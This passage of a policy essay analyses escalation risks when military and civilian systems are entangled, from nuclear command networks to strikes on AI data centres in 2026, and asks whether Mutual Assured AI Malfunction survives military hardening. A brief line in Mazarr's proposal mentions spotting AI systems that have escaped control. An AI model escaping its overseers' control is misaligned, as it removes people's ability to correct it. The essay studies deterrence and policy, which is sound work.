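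Cyber operations could start any of these sequences with less provocation. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that a state that finds foreign code in its command network may not be able to quickly tell whether the code is meant to steal information or disable the system. Even if the code can only collect information, whoever planted it could use the same opening to plant more harmful code. Code meant for a conventional network might also spread to a nuclear one, and a state might blame its opponent for a third party's intrusion.

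A skilful cyberattack may also leave no trace until someone tries to launch a missile and fails. A government that knows this could suspect an attack without any direct evidence, or blame hackers for a fault in an ageing computer. Acton suggests that operators might be especially tempted to blame hackers if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible.

None of these routes requires anyone to want a nuclear war. They might also begin with an attack on AI facilities, depending on what else those facilities support.

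### Why states keep systems entangled

Money is the most common reason that nuclear and conventional forces share systems. A country that wanted separate satellites for each would have to buy and launch more of them. The United States has tended to cut back instead. Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, says that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the US nuclear C3I system with fewer backups. Russia's nuclear and conventional forces share bases for economic and administrative reasons. China's missile force would find it hard to reorganise into separate nuclear and conventional units.

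Deterrence can become a reason to keep forces entangled even if it wasn't a reason for entangling them. According to Acton and colleagues, China did not originally mix its nuclear and conventional forces to protect the conventional ones, but it has since realised that an enemy may hesitate to attack a conventional missile near a nuclear one. It is now reluctant to separate them. The United States has tried more openly to deter attacks on its shared systems. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, said that the country might respond with nuclear weapons to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear C3I. Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks that rivals may dismiss it as bluster.

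Entanglement can also grow without anyone choosing it. Russian early-warning satellites may have played no part in conventional warfare so far, because they would have had few long-range conventional missiles to detect. If the United States deploys conventional gliders, which a rocket boosts to high speed before they glide to a distant target, those satellites will probably be Russia's best means of detecting a launch. They would then become useful targets in a conventional war, even though Russia had not changed them.

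### How Russian and Chinese experts judged the danger

Until 2017, almost everyone in the modern debate was American. Carnegie then asked a Russian team and a Chinese team how serious they thought the risk was and whether their countries' strategists agreed. Both teams interviewed officials, officers and analysts, who spoke anonymously.

The Russian authors, Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, thought even a local war could escalate rapidly into a global nuclear one. They said politicians and officers in Russia underestimated this danger because they assumed that any decision to use nuclear weapons would be deliberate and rational. The three replied that great powers had often come close to war through a series of moves that each side considered defensive. Neither side wanted war in the Cuban missile crisis, but the three thought only luck had prevented it.

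They were less worried than the Russian leadership about a conventional strike that destroyed most of the country's nuclear weapons. A deputy prime minister had said that such a strike could eliminate 90% of Russia's strategic forces within hours. The authors cited a calculation that an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles, each accurate to about 5 metres, to be 95% certain of destroying one missile silo. With an accuracy of 8 metres, it would need 35. One Russian missile field has about 90 silos, so the less accurate missiles would give a total of:

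90 × 35 = 3,150

That is for a single field, and many others are out of range of sea-launched missiles. Preparing such an attack would also take so long that Russia would notice. The calculation gives Russian leaders good reason to be calmer, but it does not show that they are. Putin has publicly described a disarming conventional strike as an existing strategy.

Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who wrote the Chinese chapter, agreed that the risk was real and growing but thought China's policies made it somewhat less serious than many foreigners believed. Most Chinese experts fully trusted China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Many also held that how a country deploys a weapon matters more than the technology. Some suspected that Americans talked about escalation to discourage China from modernising its forces.

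The two authors also found cases in which each side might misjudge the other's reaction. The United States says the THAAD missile-defence system it has deployed in South Korea is there to stop North Korean missiles. Chinese experts concluded that its real purpose was to counter China, and argued that China should be ready to attack it in a war. Beijing would regard such an attack as understandable, but Washington would probably see it as extremely provocative.

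Acton concluded from the two chapters that leaders who think accidental escalation is unlikely have less reason to guard against it in peacetime. He also concluded that, in a war, they are more likely to assume the enemy's ambiguous actions are deliberate.

### The case against the theory

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, reject most of this. In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), they argue that the theory rests on a false choice between using nuclear weapons and losing them. A government that fears losing its weapons could also negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons or hide its missiles. Firing first at a country that can still retaliate is nearly always worse than any of these, because it invites the attack the government fears.

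Kroenig and Massa also doubt that defenders would have time to act. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, first detected 100 kilometres away, arrives in six minutes. In that time the defenders would have to identify it, inform their leaders, decide on nuclear war and launch. Many American aircraft are also hard to detect. Kroenig and Massa suggest that entanglement, if it has any effect, may be calming. Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike less tempting, and leaders who fear escalation may avoid attacking shared systems.

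Their historical evidence comes from wars in which countries used such weapons without drawing a nuclear response. American bombers of nuclear-capable types fought Soviet pilots over Korea. India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the United States and its allies destroyed Iraq's command network, and Saddam Hussein still did not use his chemical weapons.

The argument about rational choice is a strong case against the idea that a government would launch a full nuclear attack out of fear, but Acton doesn't rely on that idea. He expects threats, alerts and wider conventional strikes to be more likely than immediate nuclear use. Kroenig and Massa list sensible alternatives, but Acton thinks several of them, such as sending submarines to sea and putting bombers on alert, could look to the other side like preparations to attack. Their six-minute example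 is also limited because it involves a single approaching bomber, whereas officials who had lost a satellite might have hours or days to draw the wrong conclusion.

The historical cases tell us little about C3I, because most involve aircraft and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no one has ever made a blinding attack on a nuclear-armed state's command system, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other. The lack of such a war is as much a problem for Acton, who infers the danger from weapons' capabilities, military doctrines and how frightened officials might reason. Entanglement has never led to the use of nuclear weapons. The evidence is enough to treat escalation in a major war as a serious possibility, but not to estimate how likely it is.

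### A test in 2025

The war in Ukraine came closer to a real test than any earlier case. In June 2025, Ukraine sent 117 drones against airfields across Russia in Operation Spider Web. It was apparently aiming at the aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at Ukraine, but it disabled an estimated 10 to 13 bombers that could also carry nuclear weapons. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) reports that some Russian experts raised the possibility of a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but there was no such clamour among officials.

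Russia's restraint is all the more striking because in 2024 it had widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons to include aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support, which is how Moscow describes Ukraine. Russia's response is better evidence for the sceptics than a bombing raid over Korea, because this conventional attack damaged part of a major nuclear force.

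Still, bombers are only one part of Russia's arsenal, and the attack left its missiles and submarines untouched. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and it reportedly hadn't told Washington about the operation in advance. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) argues that the outcome could have been far worse if Russia had concluded that the West was using Ukraine to weaken its nuclear forces. That is speculation, but Moscow's response depended on whom it blamed and what it thought they wanted, as well as on how many aircraft it had lost.

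### Reducing the risk

The two sides give Washington opposite advice. Kroenig and Massa want it to keep building weapons that have both nuclear and conventional roles, keep rivals' systems that serve both kinds of forces on its target lists, and warn those rivals to expect attacks on those systems. A rival that disliked the risk could separate its own forces. Acton wants planners to consider the dangers of entanglement before they choose targets or buy equipment. He proposes making a senior Pentagon official, probably the under secretary for policy, responsible for ensuring that they do.

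Acton's simplest proposal is to teach leaders that such misunderstandings can happen. An American president who knew that Russia might attack a warning satellite for conventional reasons would have at least one other explanation to consider before responding. This costs almost nothing and would be worth doing even if the sceptics were mostly right. Tougher C3I systems would help more but cost more, and he admits that no design is perfect. A few excellent satellites make tempting targets, while a large number of simpler ones would each do less.

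Restraint in choosing targets can also have serious drawbacks. NATO has few troops in the Baltic states and would need time to reinforce them, so in a war there it would probably strike deep inside Russia, including at C3I systems, to slow a Russian advance. Acton points out a larger permanent force there would make those strikes less necessary, though Moscow would certainly find it provocative.

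He suggests that, when relations improve, states ban testing anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the most important warning and communication satellites, and adopt a norm against cyber interference with C3I. Russia and the United States held initial discussions in 2021 about putting nuclear command systems off limits to cyber operations. Wan now finds little direct dialogue of any kind among nuclear-armed states. He recommends that they begin by updating existing agreements, as Norway and Russia did in 2021 when they extended their rules on incidents at sea to cover remotely operated vehicles in deep water.

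## What happens when armed forces and civilians share data centres?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. AWS said a drone had landed near it, according to Fortune (2026), so Iran may have been aiming at something else. RUSI, a British defence institute, thinks Iran very probably meant to hit the two UAE sites, because its drones were striking other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is a large building. Nobody has documented an earlier case of a country at war deliberately bombing commercial data centres.

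The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments, and people in the UAE also lost access to food-delivery apps. In September, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS had given up on recovering data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. AWS's whole Bahrain region was offline.

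Bahrain had come under attack again by then. A drone struck an Amazon data centre there on 1 April, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech. In July, Iran International's *IRGC says it struck Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main facility in the country. Satellite images showed damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

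The evidence for a strike in Dubai is much weaker. On 2 April the IRGC said it had hit a data centre there belonging to the American software company Oracle. Xinhua's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026) reported that the city's media office called this false. The authorities later acknowledged that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, according to W.Media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, but their statement did not mention a data centre.

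Iran's own data centres also came under attack. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. On 11 March a strike hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah, which is largely responsible for paying Iran's soldiers and the IRGC. The Jerusalem Post expected the damage to interrupt those payments. It did not name the attacker, but the Georgia Tech article says that American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. Iran's foreign minister described the target as a bank branch full of employees. Within hours, an Iranian military spokesman named American- and Israeli-linked banks as targets, according to American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat*.

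### Did the Gulf sites serve American forces?

Iranian state television said the IRGC had attacked the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the fullest legal study of the strikes, notes that it is unclear how bombing a building could reveal this. The Intercept understands the statement to mean that Iran wanted to highlight the role, which makes more sense. In another statement, reported by NDTV, the IRGC called a Bahrain site an "intelligence data centre" that helped the American army.

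No public evidence confirms that the sites had any military role, but there are reasons to think it possible. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's $9 billion contract for military cloud services. American forces reportedly kept using Anthropic's Claude during the war, and Claude relies heavily on Amazon's data centres. Armed forces that need fast results also benefit from nearby data centres, because data takes time to travel. But American rules require contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official grants an exception. Just Security therefore suspects that any military work at the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing files.

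RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew either way, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten off foreign investors and disrupt daily life in the Gulf. The Georgia Tech article argues that the sites may have been targets of convenience because they were large, fragile and had no air defences of their own. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain, and the article counts only four that struck data centres. With so few hits, it is hard to believe that stopping American military AI was a major aim of the campaign, despite what state television announced.

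### What a cloud provider knows

The United States might have cleared up some of this uncertainty by saying what the sites did, but the owner of a data centre often couldn't say. A cloud customer rents capacity, usually without a particular building in mind. The cloud company's software spreads the work over many machines and can move it as demand changes. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that neither an attacker nor an outside observer can easily trace which data or algorithms a site is handling at a given moment. Companies have good commercial and security reasons to keep this hard to trace.

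A cloud provider can know who is paying for its machines without knowing how they are being used. The Intercept has reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli army was using their cloud services. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told the outlet that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves".

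Armed forces can also use data centres far from any war. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly kept recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until the company cut off its access in 2025. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that a country trying to deprive its enemy of computing power might feel compelled to strike sites in neutral states, widening the war.

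According to RUSI, most governments don't know in detail which essential services run on which company's cloud, or where the machines are. After an attack, officials might need days to establish what they had lost, and in the meantime they would be guessing at the attacker's purpose.

Some military computing is easier to identify because it runs at dedicated sites. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, in Iowa and northern Virginia, and Oracle runs Pentagon sites in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Google says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and separate networks with no internet connection. A rival can learn from dedicated sites where some of the military work is done, but not whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one.

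### When may an army attack a data centre?

Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The contribution can come from the site's nature, location, present use or "purpose" (its intended future use). Otherwise the site is civilian, and an attacker who is in doubt must presume that it is.

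According to Just Security, the first part is fairly easy to satisfy. A data centre that stores intelligence or runs targeting software would meet it. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon would not be enough, because the particular building has to be serving the armed forces. Holding only the personnel files of the army's park rangers would not be enough either. The attacker also has to make this judgement before the strike, so an attack meant to find out what a building did would be unlawful even if the building turned out to be full of military computers.

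Lawyers disagree about what an attacker must consider before striking a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. The dominant view is that the whole building becomes a military objective once part of it qualifies as one. The United States and Israel infer that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside when deciding whether the harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count it, and must use a more precise method if one is feasible, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm elsewhere, for example to patients whose hospital loses its systems. Losing access to a banking app doesn't count unless it leads to something much worse, such as hunger.

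Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They argue that a missile can't hit only particular servers, so bombing a data centre that civilians use risks being indiscriminate even if an army uses it too, and they call Iran's strikes likely war crimes. Just Security says the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that too little is public for a final judgement. The two disagree partly about the law and partly about how much to conclude from the absence of evidence. The stricter judgement seems more likely to be right, because an attacker must verify its target and Iran has published nothing to show that it did.

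According to Just Security, destroying one data centre still brings a definite military advantage if the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, but the advantage is small, which makes serious harm to civilians harder to justify.

It is less settled whether training AI models makes a data centre a lawful target. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips at an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that such a site does not become a target because of a model it trained in the past, but might if it were currently training a model that armed forces were using in combat. Hegseth's order that American forces receive new models within 30 days of release could complicate this, since a Chinese lawyer might argue that military use is part of the purpose of every large American training run. The argument would have to meet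 the requirement that future military use be almost certain.

These rules are a poor fit for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They depend on whether a site has a military use, but under MAIM states would act against bids for dominance, which may be purely commercial. The rules also apply only once an armed conflict exists. A state that fired a missile at a rival's data centre in peacetime would start one, as Just Security says Iran did with the UAE and Bahrain.

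### Sabotage as an opening blow

To see whether Acton's routes to escalation could apply to AI, imagine a large American campus that trains frontier models, runs software for hospitals and banks, and helps commanders sort intelligence and plan operations. China comes to suspect that a recursion is under way there. (The countries could just as well be reversed.)

Acton's misinterpreted warning, in which a state mistakes a limited operation for preparation for a larger attack, carries over most directly:

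1. Chinese agents sabotage the power supply to stop the training.
2. The same supply feeds the servers that American commanders in the Pacific use. Hospitals and banks lose service too.
3. American officials see that military software has failed and suspect China. They don't know that Beijing was worried about a training run.
4. Some of them expect an attack on Taiwan to begin in just this way, by confusing commanders and disrupting life at home. They send ships towards the island and prepare to disable Chinese satellites.
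5. Chinese officials, who thought they had done something limited, see the United States mobilising and prepare for war.

If the training chips had been at a separate site, the commanders would have kept their software and the attack would have been easier to interpret. It would still have been an attack on American soil, but the officials would have had one less reason to connect it with Taiwan.

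China could try to prevent the mistake by explaining its escalation ladder in advance, as the MAIM proposal recommends. But covert sabotage depends on hiding who did it. China couldn't explain its motive without admitting the attack, which would make it harder for an American president to let the matter pass. Explanation is therefore hardest on the lower rungs of the ladder, which are supposed to be the safer ones.

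The opposite error is also possible. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might bomb a Chinese data centre because it was helping missile crews find American ships. If the same site trained China's best models, Beijing might conclude that Washington was using the war to secure a permanent lead in AI. This is very close to what Acton calls an incidental attack, and it could happen without anyone having thought about MAIM, as long as armed forces and AI laboratories use the same buildings.

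### Fear of losing the campus

The fear of losing weapons causes crisis instability in the nuclear case, and AI has a similar problem. A government that feared for its AI campus might rush an unfinished model into military service with less testing than it would normally want. It might copy the model to other sites, which a rival could mistake for an attempt to hide a bid. Or it might attack the rival's data centres first.

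The pressure to use AI before losing it should usually be weaker than in the nuclear case, because a government can launch a missile it expects to lose but can't do much with a half-trained model. The temptation to attack first is more serious, because each side's position in a race depends on its lead over the other. If both countries leave their AI open to sabotage, as MAIM requires, the one that strikes first may come out ahead, at least until the other retaliates. This temptation makes it easier to understand Mazarr's worry that MAIM would leave rivals watching each other with near paranoia.

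Acton uses "damage-limitation window" to describe the fear of losing the means to limit harm in a nuclear war. That fear could arise if the campus helped American forces track mobile missiles and its servers began to fail. Officials might then feel pressure to act against the missiles while they could still find them.

China can sabotage a training run while it is running in one place. Destroying the campus achieves much less once the run is complete and copies of the model exist elsewhere. Chinese officials who believed that the model would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage would therefore want to act before they were sure of this.

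Sabotaging a training run might well succeed, unlike nuclear damage limitation, so the pressure to act early would be better founded. That pressure depends on believing that one model could decide the contest, which many influential people in China reportedly don't believe.

### How data centres differ from satellites

American officials know what an early-warning satellite does. If Russia attacked one during a war, they would have to work out why it had done so. If the target is a data centre that runs military AI, the attacker may not know what the centre does, and the victim may not have a complete list of its uses either, so there is more that both sides could misjudge.

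Peacetime partly offsets this. Officials in a war expect the worst and may have minutes to respond, but when forces are not on high alert, officials would first suspect an equipment fault if a data centre failed. Investigators could take days to find evidence of sabotage, and leaders could telephone each other. The delay would not help much if another attack followed the first, but it probably makes a sudden overreaction less likely than in Acton's wartime cases.

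Software can also be moved to another data centre, while a satellite's functions generally can't be moved. Most AWS customers in the Gulf resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach. Those who had not prepared did worse. MongoDB told users of its database service in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their databases in Bahrain were not running and could not be moved or backed up. An army that kept its command software running in several places would have less to fear from losing one site, and so less reason to escalate.

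However, the ability to move computing work between data centres can weaken restraint as well as support it. To stop a project spread over several sites, a state would have to attack them all at about the same time, perhaps in more than one country. A coordinated attack on a dozen data centres would look much more like the start of a war than a power failure at one would. Large training runs are harder to move than ordinary software because they need thousands of advanced chips working together. The training run a saboteur wants to stop may therefore stay where it is, while military software the saboteur never meant to hit can be moved elsewhere. That would be the best outcome, but it depends on the victim having prepared for the attack.

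The most important difference is that losing a data centre need not threaten a nuclear deterrent. A submarine can launch its missiles without a commercial cloud. Even if the whole campus burned down, the United States could still retaliate against any nuclear attack, and its leaders would know it. This limits their reason for fear and makes an attack on AI facilities less likely to turn nuclear than an attack on warning satellites.

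The limit holds only while governments keep nuclear command and warning off shared systems. American nuclear command already shares much of its equipment with conventional forces. If software in a commercial data centre helped officers judge whether a missile launch was real, sabotage of a training run in the same building could interfere with nuclear warning, and the saboteur might not know it.

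### From the Gulf to Washington and Beijing

Part of the Gulf experience probably applies to stronger powers. Iran attacked commercial data centres without knowing whether they served its enemies, so the uncertainty did not protect them. Both sides' data centres were attacked within the first week. In a war between the United States and China, each would have better intelligence than Iran did and far more reason to think that the other's commercial sites were being used for military work. Commanders on both sides would probably want to attack such sites early.

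Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf states, including Amazon's in Bahrain, are poor evidence of whether China would sabotage an American data centre in peacetime. Iran was not trying to stop anyone's bid for dominance. American and Israeli bombs were already falling on Tehran, so no one had to wonder whether an attack on a data centre meant that war was about to begin. The targets were also outside the United States, whereas a Chinese attack on the Indiana site would hit the home territory of a nuclear power that had not yet gone to war, and Beijing would have to expect retaliation in kind.

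The later strikes in Bahrain add a complication that Acton's satellites don't have, because the IRGC described them as reprisals for events unrelated to computing. In April, it presented an attack on Amazon as revenge for assassinations, and in July it said it was retaliating for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction. A data centre suits reprisals because it is expensive, belongs to a famous company and has few people inside. If states come to treat data centres as ordinary targets for reprisal, officials will have to consider after an attack that the attacker may have wanted to stop a training run, disable a command system, or simply punish their state for something else.

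## Can a state that fights with AI leave its AI open to sabotage?

Armed forces that expect attacks on data centres will want to protect the ones they use. But Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so a state that accepts MAIM has to limit that protection. Better intelligence would not remove this conflict, because even if China knew exactly what every American chip was doing, it could deter a bid for dominance only if it could still stop one.

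### The missile-defence precedent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want rival states to reach formal understandings that they will not fortify their AI projects. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A country with a good missile shield might attack first and count on the shield to stop whatever missiles its victim had left. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to remain vulnerable. Each could defend two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 they cut this to one site. A fortified AI project would worry rivals for a similar reason, because its owner could seek dominance without fearing sabotage.

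Armed forces gave up less under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty than they would under a ban on fortifying AI. The treaty mainly left cities exposed. Both sides kept protecting their nuclear weapons in concrete silos and submarines, and the United States used its one permitted site to guard a missile field. An AI campus, by contrast, might be both the site that rivals want exposed and the place where commanders' software runs.

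The treaty's negotiators also faced an ambiguous technology. They set no limit on defences against aircraft, but a good anti-aircraft missile might also hit an incoming warhead. So the two governments promised not to give their air defences that ability or test them against long-range missiles. Each could watch for such tests from outside the other's territory. Data centres offer no comparable sign, because the same concrete, guards and spare generators would protect a site from wartime attack or a bid from sabotage.

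For now, states' AI is likely to stay vulnerable to sabotage even without an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest AI data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They doubt that a state could fix all this quickly and stay competitive, because doing so would take money and effort away from research. But this constrains a defence ministry less than a company in a race, because the ministry has its own budget and routinely pays for protection it may never need.

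### Hardening as a signal

Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider all hardening hostile, but they advise states to avoid any that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. In one sequence they describe, other governments first show their discomfort with a project through limited sabotage and demands for transparency. If the state ignores the demands and hardens the project anyway, those governments have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and can consider stronger measures.

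A state that fights with AI could go through the same sequence innocently. Suppose American commanders in the Pacific plan operations with software that runs on a campus where a company also trains new models. China, worried about the training, disrupts the campus's cooling for a day as a warning. The Pentagon sees an attack on a military system. It adds guards and backup power, moves some of the work to secret sites, and refuses to discuss a building that holds its war plans. Almost any army would do the same, but China has now seen a warning met with hardening and a refusal to talk, the pattern that Hendrycks and Khoja regard as proof.

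This seems a more serious problem for MAIM than the general difficulty of reading a rival's intentions, because the warning itself produces the false evidence. China also can't explain a covert warning without admitting to it.

### What armies and analysts now propose

Current advice to governments mostly favours more protection. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2026, call data centres "key terrain" that commanders must plan to defend. They worry most about megacampuses, which concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places. One site in Texas is planned to draw 11 gigawatts, and a proposed campus in Utah would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline. Vogt and Kollars think distance gives sites inside the United States and China some protection, but they still want planners to prepare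 for sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes, which are the methods a rival would use to enforce MAIM.

The war between Ukraine and Russia has given this advice some urgency. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk to AI*, by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Russians had trouble sending emails, making payments and finding their way around. Two of the sites were used for both cloud computing and AI training, and the three held supercomputers with American chips that Russia will struggle to replace. Martin therefore expects the strikes to set back Russian AI, although Russia is too far behind for this to affect the global race. Nobody has suggested that Ukraine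 was trying to stop a bid for dominance, but it still damaged AI development because the chips were in buildings it had other reasons to hit.

Russian commentators soon called for defences. In a column for the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *It Is Time to Study How to Disable and Protect Data Centres*, Ramm (2026) noted that many data centres already have a protective outer shell around their inner rooms. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at a Russian security company, told Vesti.ru (*Data Centres in the Crosshairs*, 2026) that data centres need protection from drones as much as oil refineries do. He said that private companies could not legally buy anti-drone systems until recently and still have no specialists to run them.

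American experts have also put protection first. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 people from industry, government and research ranked ways to make AI more secure. They judged a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI to be the most important. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security, but the ranking is unsurprising, since few security officials would recommend leaving a valuable system open to foreign attack. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, likewise urges policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centres.

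How much each of these proposals would damage MAIM depends on whether it also protects the training of new models.

| Measure | Why an army would want it | Effect on a rival's ability to stop a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against drones | They stop cheap attacks | Small: a major power has other methods |
| Copies of military software at several sites | Commanders can keep working if one site fails | Small: the training run stays where it is |
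| Better cybersecurity and staff checks | They keep out spies and saboteurs | Large: they close off the quieter forms of sabotage |
| Training spread over hidden sites | Some of it would survive a war | Large: the rival must find and hit every site |
| A buried training campus | It could survive missiles | Large, though slow construction gives rivals warning |

States could accept the first two measures under MAIM without much difficulty. Cybersecurity is harder to reconcile with MAIM because it would leave a rival with only the more violent ways of stopping a bid for AI dominance. Yet every government wants it, if only to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model, and no rival could reasonably call it a drastic escalation. An army could therefore weaken MAIM considerably without fortifying its data centers.

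### The RAND commentary and the replies to it

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their first doubt was whether the threat of sabotage was credible. Mazarr later restated this doubt, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

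They also saw no obvious threshold for deciding when to act, and thought intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war. They did not expect the threat to deter a state that would lose about as much by stopping as by defying it. Mazarr adds that a state might reach superintelligence in time to use it to prevent the attack.

Their most serious objection, which Mazarr still makes, was that a standing threat to attack on ambiguous evidence would make war more likely. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

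Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats to sabotage AI projects are credible because frontier AI development is currently exposed, with large data centres, lax security and fragile chip supplies. On the lack of a threshold for sabotage, they name intelligence recursion as an activity that would clearly warrant disruption. They also think threats could push a state that refused to stop towards safer research, if rivals tied the most severe threats to the riskiest methods.

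The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid would be self-defence. Few people accept that today, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change, as it did with nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They blame the hair trigger on the race itself, not on MAIM.

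I think Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument on credibility for now. Stopping one project does not necessarily require hitting hundreds of targets, and a capable intelligence service could reach a single campus with poor security. But their argument depends on conditions that armed forces are trying to change. If the Pentagon improves security at its suppliers and spreads its computing over dozens of protected sites, a saboteur will face a situation much like the one the RAND researchers described, with too many targets and no quiet way to reach them. Military adoption could therefore make the RAND objection correct, even if it was wrong when the researchers raised it.

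The hair-trigger risk is harder to dismiss, because better protection would leave less time for sabotage. A Chinese official who expected the best American laboratory to move into a fortified site next year would have a reason to sabotage it this year. Sites are also vulnerable during construction. A few days after the Yandex attacks, Ukraine hit a data centre that Russia's largest bank was still building.

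A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives formal support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the temptation to sabotage exists even without a doctrine that recommends it. The paper first models the race between the United States and China as a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in this model both choose sabotage. The result follows from the assumed payoffs, though, and real governments deal with each other repeatedly. The paper goes on to model repeated play, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes.

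### Plans that welcome hardening

Protection could change the payoffs in that game, since a state gains little from sabotage that usually fails. Mueller argues for this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues and lists ways to make attacks fail: intercepting them, concealing, disguising or hardening facilities, and keeping enough spares to recover. He warns that a state pays for most of this in advance, and that defences with gaps may be worth little because the attacker can choose the weakest point. Making success unlikely is also not enough if the attacker has little to lose by trying. A cyberattack with a 2% chance of delaying a rival's project may still look worthwhile if nobody can trace it.

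Threatening to retaliate in kind might not deter such attacks either. Mueller, citing the RAND commentary, compares a state losing the race to a chess player who would trade a rook for a queen. The leading state has more to lose from an exchange of sabotage, so it has more reason to rely on protection.

Mazarr has built a complete alternative to MAIM around this idea, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

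- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. They also work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
- **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and improves its ability to trace attacks and to spot AI systems that have escaped control.
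- **Continued investment.** The United States keeps developing and applying AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- **Resilience.** The United States hides, disperses, duplicates and defends its AI facilities. It also prepares society as a whole, with stronger cybersecurity, plans for recovering from disasters, and practice at working when systems are only partly available.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important element because he expects a long series of separate dangers, such as an engineered disease or an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, more than a sudden grab for total power. He compares resilience to the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War. A state that could absorb an attack on its AI and still retaliate, with whatever tools it chose, would give its rival little reason to attack.

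Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also draws on the Cold War. In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack can respond afterwards, so its owner doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these appear. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whichever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. It is not meant to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

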